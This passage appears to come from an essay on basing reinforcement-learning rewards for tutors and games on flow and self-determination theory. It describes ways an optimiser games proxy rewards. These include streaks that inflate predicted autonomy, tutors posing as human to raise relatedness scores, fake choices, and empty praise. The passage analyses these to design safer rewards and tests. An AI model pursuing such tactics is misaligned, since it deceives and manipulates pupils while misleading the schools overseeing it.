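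reward = −|challenge − skill|

A reward based on flow can penalize the gap between challenge and skill, so that it is highest, at zero, when the two are equal. The designer then has to measure both on a common scale, which is difficult. Studios often use the win rate to measure challenge, but in Biemer and Cooper's experiment it was a poor guide to how hard players thought a game was.

Even with perfect measurements, this reward can favour the wrong tasks, because it measures how well a task suits the pupil rather than what the pupil gets out of it. Suppose one pupil has a skill of 3 and gets tasks of difficulty 3 all year without improving. Another starts at 3, always gets tasks one level above their current skill, and ends the year at 6. The tutor earns a perfect score of 0 per task for the first pupil and −1 per task for the second. Changing the target to one level above the pupil's skill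 would give the second pupil's tutor a perfect score, but a tutor could then earn the same score by giving the first pupil tasks of difficulty 4 all year, even if the pupil still didn't improve.

The Taipei tutor had this kind of reward: it earned points for matching each problem to the student's estimated skill. This approach seems to have worked, but the researchers can tell only because they also gave the students an exam.

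### Measuring flow

A designer could try to reward flow itself instead of the conditions for it, but would then need to measure it. Li describes flow as a measurable parameter, but researchers have measured it in many ways. The review *Advancing our understanding of psychological flow* covers 236 sources from 2012 to 2019, which together measured 108 flow-related constructs with 141 instruments and identified 84 possible causes. Many agreed on a core of optimal challenge, absorption and a sense of effortless control. But a reward has to be a single number, and two studios trying to maximise flow could easily end up maximising different things.

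Most measures of flow rely on people's reports of their own experience, but people in flow stop paying attention to themselves. Asking players during a game is likely to end the flow. Asking them afterwards relies on memory and, like the exam in Taipei, gives only one score for many choices. A studio could train a model to predict players' answers from how they play, but that would be another proxy, and a program could learn to produce the same patterns of play without the experience of flow.

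Challenge–skill balance, the best-known condition for flow, is also less closely linked to flow than designers tend to assume. Pooled results from 28 studies show a moderate relationship between balance and flow, and a smaller one between balance and intrinsic motivation. The relationship was weaker in work and education than in other settings. Even a correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would call moderate or strong, would leave three quarters of the variation in flow unexplained. Some of the relationship may also follow from how flow is defined. If a questionnaire counts challenge–skill balance as one of the nine parts of flow, people who report a good balance automatically get higher flow scores.

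The balance between challenge and skill still predicted flow about as reliably as any other condition, as did clear goals and a sense of control. Matching difficulty to skill is therefore a sensible starting point for a designer. But it's a poor basis for a reward that a program will maximise over millions of sessions, because the reward would leave out most of what determines flow.

### Has flow theory misled game designers?

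*Reframing Game Difficulty in Player-Game Interaction* (Guo, 2024) expands on Guo and colleagues' criticism that difficulty adjustment relies too heavily on flow theory. Most studies of difficulty adjustment aim either for flow or for a challenge that is neither too easy nor too hard. Guo finds that almost 20 years of this research have produced few commercial successes and doubtful benefits for players' experience. In games for training or teaching, adjusting the difficulty often helps with the training but makes no difference to how players rate the experience.

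Guo argues that flow theory gave designers a single goal and discouraged them from considering others. Guo separates *objective difficulty*, the demands a game makes, from *subjective difficulty*, how hard the player finds it. In an experiment with a tile-matching game, the two matched only partly. Greater objective difficulty increased engagement but worsened players' experience and lowered their confidence in their own ability. If that holds more widely, no level of difficulty is best for everything, and designers have to decide what a game is for before choosing one. Guo proposes a design process that begins with this decision.

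The criticism of the goal seems right. A horror game may need players to feel outmatched, and a training game for older people may need to push them harder than they would like. The disappointing results may not count against flow theory, though, because many systems adjust difficulty by objective measures such as wins or health points, while the theory concerns the balance that players *perceive*. A system that tracked perceived difficulty accurately might do better, but it would need frequent answers from players.

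The field trials at Electronic Arts and in the other puzzle game increased play, but the companies designed them to keep people playing and nobody measured flow, so they don't settle the question either.

### The absorbed gambler

Absorption wouldn't be a safe reward even if a program could measure it perfectly, as slot machines show. Suppose a woman plays one for four hours after work. She has a clear goal, to line up the symbols, and gets feedback every six seconds. She stops noticing the people around her, forgets her worries and is surprised to find it's midnight. By then, she is using her winnings only to pay for more spins, so she is arguably playing for the sake of playing. If each spin costs £1 and the machine keeps 8% of the money on average, she loses about £48 an hour, or £192 for the evening.

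A program rewarded for how absorbed a slot machine player is could learn to keep her playing by removing the pauses between spins or timing small wins to hold her attention. She could report most features of flow and still be worse off than if she had become bored and gone home.

Defenders of flow can reply that a gambler absorbed in a slot machine isn't in flow. Flow requires a challenge that matches the person's skill and grows as that skill improves, and a slot machine involves no skill. On this view, a climber's absorption seems more valuable because the climber is becoming better at something difficult.

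This is a fair point about the definition, but in practice the program would need to tell the climber from the gambler. Questions about concentration and lost time wouldn't separate them, because both would give similar answers. Questions about skill might not either, because the theory concerns perceived skill, and a gambler who believes in pressing the button at the right moment may sincerely report a good match between challenge and ability. A better test would be whether experienced players do better than beginners, which they don't on a slot machine. But this replaces flow with measured improvement, which is close to learning progress and has the same problems with noise and slow skills.

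The skill requirement also doesn't rule out harm. A man can study poker for years, improve steadily and find every game absorbing, yet still lose his rent money each month to better players. Similarly, a student can face real challenges and improve at a puzzle game while staying up until 3 a.m. before a 9 a.m. exam. Whether an activity is good for someone depends partly on what they lose by doing it and what it replaces, and people in flow are unusually bad at keeping track of either.

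Requiring growth would also exclude some absorption that does people good. A retired pianist might play the same Schubert sonata every evening, no better than last year, and feel happier afterward. A program that rewarded only growing skill would keep suggesting harder pieces.

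## Self-determination theory as a source of rewards

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed *self-determination theory*, the last of Li's three suggestions. They argue that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Ryan and Deci (2022) call these needs "essential nutriments" for growth and wellness. The theory gives a reason to think that a retired pianist benefits from playing the same sonata every evening, even though she isn't getting any better at it, because she chose it and it matters to her. It looks like a better source of rewards for wellbeing than flow theory, because it makes a claim about what people need to thrive, while flow theory mainly describes what absorption is like.

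### The three needs

*Autonomy* is a sense of initiative and ownership in what one does, and it doesn't depend on having many options. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, point out that choosing between things one doesn't want provides no autonomy, while someone with no options can still feel autonomous if they accept the value of what they are doing. A pupil who can pick any of 12 worksheets has little autonomy if they all seem pointless. A trainee nurse who sees the value of calculating doses correctly may feel autonomous even on a compulsory course.

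*Competence* is a feeling of mastery, a sense that one can succeed and grow. It isn't the same as a high score. A ten-year-old who gets 20 out of 20 on sums she could do at seven has little reason to feel that she is growing.

*Relatedness* is a sense of belonging and connection, which people get when others treat them with respect and care. Being around others isn't enough, since someone can play an online match with 99 strangers and not feel connected to any of them.

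### Reasons for practising

Ryan and Deci also order people's reasons for acting by how autonomous those reasons are. Suppose a girl has practised fractions on an app for 60 days in a row.

| Kind of motivation | Why she practises |
|---|---|
| External | Her parents give her screen time for it |
| Introjected | She would feel ashamed to break her streak |
| Identified | She wants to be a nurse and knows she will need fractions |
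| Integrated | She also sees working carefully with numbers as part of who she is |
| Intrinsic | She enjoys the puzzles |

The first two kinds are controlled, and the other three are autonomous. The theory's term for having no reason to act is *amotivation*. The app's records could look the same in all five cases, but Ryan and Deci report that, across hundreds of studies, more autonomous motivation is associated with better learning and wellbeing.

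Li's proposal mentions intrinsic motivation, but a school should also care about identified motivation, which is doing something because you value what it leads to, since a lot of useful practice isn't fun. An AI tutor rewarded only for pupils' enjoyment would learn to avoid irregular verbs, even with pupils who want to learn them.

### When rewards reduce interest

Psychologists use "reward" for something a person receives, such as money or a badge, whereas in reinforcement learning it is a number that the program receives and the pupil never sees. But a program that is rewarded when pupils practise may learn to give them badges because badges get them to practise more.

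Deci and others have found that such rewards can make people less motivated to do an activity for its own sake. In a typical experiment, people work on interesting puzzles, and some of them expect to be paid. The researchers then leave everyone alone with the puzzles and other things to do, and record how long they choose to continue with the puzzles. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), by Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan, pooled 128 studies. The table gives the effects on this free-choice behaviour in standard deviations, with a rough equivalent in a learning app.

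| What people had to do for the reward | Equivalent in an app | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take part in the task | Points for practising each day | −0.40 |
| Finish it | A badge for completing a unit | −0.36 |
| Do it well | A prize for scoring over 90% | −0.28 |

An effect of −0.40 means the average rewarded person showed less free-choice interest than about two thirds of unrewarded people. Rewards had smaller effects on self-reported interest, at −0.15 when given for taking part and −0.17 when given for finishing. Positive feedback increased interest.

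Other psychologists dispute how much this matters. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the experiments and concluded that the harm was limited and easy to prevent in practice. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed, but they were defending their own theory and meta-analysis. A later analysis from the sceptical side again found that rewards are not harmful in general, and researchers still disagree, especially about workplaces. The evidence is good enough to take seriously the risk that expected, tangible rewards reduce people's interest in something they already enjoy. There is much less reason to worry about rewarding a pupil for a task that never interested them, since they have little interest to lose.

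These experiments predate today's learning apps, so applying them to points and streaks takes some guesswork. A score showing that a pupil now gets eight answers right out of ten, up from five, is mostly feedback. A streak that resets after a missed day is more like a reward for turning up, the kind with the largest negative effect. The theory predicts that the streak could increase practice while weakening the pupil's interest in mathematics.

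An app's usual data wouldn't show this loss of interest. The experiments detect it by taking the reward away, but an app can keep its streaks running forever. A company could test for it by removing the streak for a random 5% of users and checking whether they still practise as much as similar users who never had one.

### Games and other products

In 2006, Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski applied the theory to video games. They found that players who felt more autonomy and competence in a game tended to enjoy it more and be keener to play again. In online games with many players, relatedness mattered too.

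Self-determination theory could help explain why players are drawn both to punishing games such as Flappy Bird and to relaxing ones such as Animal Crossing, a puzzle raised in *How Difficulty Affects Player Engagement in Digital Games* (Kowlessar, 2020). A player who dies 50 times but gets a little further each time may feel competent, and one who spends an evening rearranging a virtual garden may feel autonomous. But because the theory fits both kinds of game so easily, a designer can't use it to decide which kind to make.

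Li's proposal draws on METUX, a model that Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Ryan published in 2018 for applying the theory to technology. In METUX, the three needs are assessed separately in several "spheres of experience", from the product's interface to the rest of the user's life. A product can meet a need in one sphere and frustrate it in another. For example, a chatbot may be easy to control and good at helping with essays, while its user gradually stops asking friends for help.

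In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students who relied on AI described their work as empty and hollow. The researchers attribute this to thwarted needs for autonomy and competence. Their interpretation rests on the students' accounts, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But a reward based on whether the assistant felt easy to use could miss it completely.

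In 2020, April Tyack and Elisa Mekler reviewed how games researchers use self-determination theory and criticised much of the work for engaging with the theory only superficially. Its popularity in games research is therefore not good evidence to a designer that it has been tested many times.

### Building the reward

A mathematics app could turn the three needs into a reward in four steps:

1. **Questions.** After a session, the pupil rates three statements from 1 to 7, such as "I could see the point of what I was doing", "I got better at something" and "Somebody cared how I was doing". A serious questionnaire would have several statements for each need.
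2. **Weights.** The designer combines the three ratings into one number, for example by averaging them.
3. **Sampling.** With 10,000 pupils and five sessions each per week, the app has 50,000 sessions. It picks 5% of them at random before they start, so that it also asks pupils who leave early. Each pupil gets the questions about once a month. If 40% answer, the app collects 1,000 sets of ratings per week.
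4. **Prediction.** For every other session, a reward model estimates the ratings from pupils' behaviour, such as how often they ask for hints or do optional exercises.

As with the three lesson plans, an average can favour a version of the app that meets some needs very well and another badly. Ryan and Deci hold that thwarting any one need does damage, which seems to support scoring the app by its lowest rating instead.

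A mathematics app would probably get its lowest rating for relatedness, so a program trained on that rating might start acting like the pupil's friend, even though the pupil may already have plenty of friends in class. The theory is about what people need in their lives as a whole, and doesn't imply that every product should meet all three needs.

The prediction step is riskier. Suppose that 20% of pupils do optional exercises and rate their autonomy 5.5 on average, while the rest rate it 4.5. The model learns to predict higher autonomy for pupils who do optional exercises. The program then introduces a streak, and the share doing them rises to 60%.

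| | Before the streak | After the streak |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils doing optional exercises | 20% | 60% |
| Average autonomy the model predicts | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Average autonomy pupils would report | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The last row shows the result if the 40% who joined in because of the streak feel pushed and would rate their autonomy 4.0. In that case, the program has increased its reward by making pupils feel less autonomous. New questionnaires would eventually correct the model, but the program could then find another behaviour that the model scores too highly.

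### What does a competence score measure?

*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier analysis of nearly 40 years of texts on self-determination theory, which found four separate meanings of "competence". A tutor could choose a different exercise for each.

| Meaning | What the person notices | An exercise that would provide it |
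|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Their actions have effects | A shop game in which every coin makes the till ring |
| Skill use | They have a chance to use a skill, or are using one | A recipe that requires fractions the pupil already knows |
| Task performance | They are doing well at something they meant to do | Sums the pupil nearly always gets right |
| Capacity growth | Their skills are getting stronger or broader | A new kind of problem the pupil is starting to solve |

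Lintunen and colleagues matched each meaning of competence with existing rewards for artificial agents. One reward that fits effectance is the size of the change in what the agent observes after an action, divided by the square root of the number of times it has visited the resulting situation. For the same size of change, the reward on the hundredth visit is a tenth of the reward on the first. One reward that fits task performance is the negative of the distance to a chosen goal, and this reward doesn't shrink with repetition.

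Some meanings of competence overlap. Learning progress, the reward ZPDES uses, fits versions of skill use, task performance and capacity growth. But it's unclear how effectance relates to the others. Lintunen and colleagues conclude that the theory is underspecified, and that different readings of it could lead to drastically different measures. If two companies both rewarded "competence", one might build a tutor full of sound effects and the other a tutor that kept setting harder problems.

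Researchers can refine a questionnaire by asking about each meaning of competence separately. But they would then have four scores for competence alone, and someone would have to choose how to weight them.

### Who has to care?

Relatedness is also hard to measure. *I Would Not Be This Version of Myself Today* (2025), a study of meaningful experiences in games, relays the criticism that a widely used questionnaire, the Player Experience of Need Satisfaction, is based on the assumption that multiplayer features satisfy relatedness. This would make it hard to score players who feel close to a character in a single-player story or lonely in a crowded online world.

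*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reviews research in which students in classrooms that use AI report that their needs for autonomy and competence are better met, but report much smaller gains in relatedness. These studies measured how connected students felt to teachers and classmates in general, so they don't show whether a student can feel connected to an AI tutor.

*Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) sets out the idea that feedback supports relatedness when students believe a real person has engaged with their work. If students are told that feedback came from a person but doubt it, the effect could be worse than if the software had labelled it as AI feedback, because the exchange seems dishonest.

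If that is right, a tutor might find it easiest to raise its relatedness score by convincing pupils that it is human. It could also raise its competence score by praising progress on easy work, and its autonomy score by offering choices that make no difference. Pupils' answers could be sincere in every case. Few people would want a tutor that raised its scores in these ways, so the scores can't be all that matters.

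### Do higher scores do people any good?

Much of the evidence for the theory in schools comes from observing teachers. Ryan and Deci cite studies in which students with more autonomy-supportive teachers had better grades, more intrinsic motivation and lower dropout rates. But a teacher may find it easier to give freedom to a class that is already doing well, so the students' success could partly explain the teaching style.

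In an experiment by Johnmarshall Reeve and Ching-Mei Tseng, students had a controlling, neutral or autonomy-supportive teacher, and the researchers tested the students' saliva for cortisol, a hormone linked to stress. Students with the controlling teacher had more cortisol than the neutral group, and those with the supportive teacher had less. A teacher's manner can therefore affect students' stress, at least in the short term.

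Even if supportive teaching helps pupils, their autonomy scores may not be a good reward. A teacher who listens to pupils and explains why the work matters may both benefit them and raise their scores, but a program that raised the scores another way might provide none of the benefit.

### Letting children choose

In the 265-pupil trial of ZPDES in Bordeaux, Clément and colleagues also tested choice directly by comparing four versions of the money game. Children could choose which objects to buy or sell in two of the versions, one with ZPDES and one with the expert's fixed sequence. For example, a child might pick one of two toys before working out how to pay for it. The choice didn't affect how hard the exercise was.

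| | No choice of objects | Choice of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 62 children | 59 children |
| ZPDES | 76 children | 68 children |

Three times per session, the children rated how they felt by moving a cursor between "the worst time of my life" (−50) and "the best time of my life" (+50). Their totals over four sessions averaged 426 with choice and 339 without, out of a possible 600, a statistically significant difference.

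The effect of choice on learning depended on how the program picked exercises. Of all the groups, the one with ZPDES and choice improved most, and the one with the fixed sequence and choice improved least. Clément and colleagues suggest that choosing objects distracted children when the exercises didn't suit them.

A program rewarded for children's feelings would have received a higher reward for the fixed sequence with choice than for the fixed sequence alone, even though the children's test scores suggest that adding choice made the sequence worse.

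In Clément and colleagues' study, the effect of choice on a motivation questionnaire based on self-determination theory was not quite significant (p = 0.064), although their abstract states that adding choice to ZPDES enhances intrinsic motivation. Children with ZPDES and choice averaged 15.4 on the questionnaire, compared with 13.7 for those with the fixed sequence and no choice, but this difference was significant only without correction for multiple comparisons.

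The evidence about learning is fragile too. The effect of choice differed between the two systems with a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Of the 414 children who took the first test, more than a third are missing from the analysis, mostly because they didn't complete every session. The researchers also describe randomising by classroom, with 24 classes, but they analysed the children as if they were independent. Children in the same class share a teacher and influence one another, so if whole classes did get the same version, the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

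Choosing a toy also gives learners very little autonomy. Choosing the exercises would give them more, but giving learners that control has had mixed results. *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026) reviews work in which control alone rarely improved learning and sometimes hindered it, because some learners kept practising what they already knew. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (2024) cites better results when students can see estimates of their mastery, and when the student and the system share the decision.

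Letting students decide when they want help may be a good compromise. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis comparing tutoring systems with ordinary classrooms, found significant benefits for systems with hints on demand. Those systems may have been better in other ways too, so the benefits may not all come from the hints.

### Can a program maximise someone else's autonomy?

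Good teachers deliberately support their pupils' autonomy, which suggests that a program could steer a person towards feeling autonomous without defeating its own purpose. Ryan and Deci distinguish autonomy support from a lack of structure. A teacher can set clear goals and rules without pressuring pupils, and pupils can accept those rules as worthwhile.

Rewarding a tutoring system for making learners feel autonomous is difficult because the system can produce that feeling without giving them a meaningful choice. Suppose its goal is to get a boy to practise fractions. It could offer him a choice between fractions and 40 minutes of copying out times tables, so that he picks fractions. Or it could explain that he needs fractions to make a pancake recipe for four people feed seven, and let him do something else if he still isn't interested.

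He might rate his autonomy 6 out of 7 in both cases. If he found out why the tutor had offered the times tables, he would probably lower the first rating, but he has no similar reason to lower the second. If a program is trained only on his ratings, the honest approach gets no more reward than the trick. If the reward also includes the amount of practice, the trick gets more on average, because some pupils given a real way out will take it.

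A designer could reduce this incentive by telling pupils, before they give a rating, how the tutor chose their options. That would expose the trick with the times tables. It would work less well for influence that builds up slowly, because a pupil who has never had much freedom may come to expect little and rate the same lessons more highly.

So autonomy doesn't rule out planning by someone else, but it depends on facts the person may not know, such as whether the options were real. A questionnaire can't detect those facts, and the program partly controls what the person finds out.

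### The nearest existing system

In 2022, Li called self-determination theory under-explored in reinforcement learning. It still seems to be, because systems trained on a reward for satisfying the theory's three needs are hard to find. The closest recent example may be the tutor for physical skills described in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026). It has three objectives: bringing learners' self-confidence into line with their performance, keeping their workload suitable, and moving them to higher stages of skill. The algorithm adjusts the weights on these objectives using recent measures of each learner's confidence, workload and performance.

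Self-confidence is at most one part of competence, and the system has no objective for autonomy or relatedness. But it rewards a match between confidence and performance, which is a good idea for anyone who wants to use psychological scores as rewards. If a learner's performance deserves 4 out of 10, a tutor rewarded for high confidence would gain by persuading the learner that they deserve a 9, while one rewarded for the match would lose 5 points for doing so.

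This works because performance provides an independent check on confidence. Autonomy and relatedness have no equally simple check.

### Limits and tests instead of a reward

A designer can use the theory without maximising anyone's need satisfaction. *Self++* (2026), a framework for AI assistance in virtual and augmented reality, treats the three needs as design principles. For example, help should increase or fade as people learn, because fixed help will either intrude on their autonomy or give them too little support to feel competent.

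For a tutor, the reward could be pupils' results on later unaided tests, with the needs as limits. A school might require average autonomy ratings of at least 4.5, the same as under its existing lessons. Once ratings reach 4.5, the tutor gains nothing from raising them further, so it has less incentive to manipulate them. But if they fall to 4.2, the incentive returns, and offering pupils a fake choice might be the easiest way to bring ratings back up to 4.5.

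Limits on the tutor's behaviour avoid part of this problem. Reeve and Hyungshim Jang identified eight things teachers do that go with more autonomous motivation in students, including listening, acknowledging improvement, giving hints to students who seem stuck and making time for independent work. Telling students the answers and using words such as "should" went with less. A school could turn some of these findings into rules that it can check in a tutor's records:

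- Give a reason for every compulsory exercise.
- Leave time for independent work.
- Never take anything away for a missed day.
- Never claim or imply that a person wrote the tutor's messages.

Such rules can reveal faults that a reward for learning misses. EDUARDO, for example, would fail the second rule because it stopped assigning independent work during training. But the rules come from research on human teachers, and a language model could follow the first rule by attaching the same empty reason to every exercise.

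The three needs are therefore also useful as a test kept out of training. After a month, the school, rather than the company that built the tutor, could ask a random sample of pupils about them, including pupils who had stopped using the tutor. It could also turn off the points and reminders for some pupils and see who still practised. If fractions scores had risen but more pupils said they felt pushed, the school could look at what the tutor had been telling them before deciding whether to keep using it.
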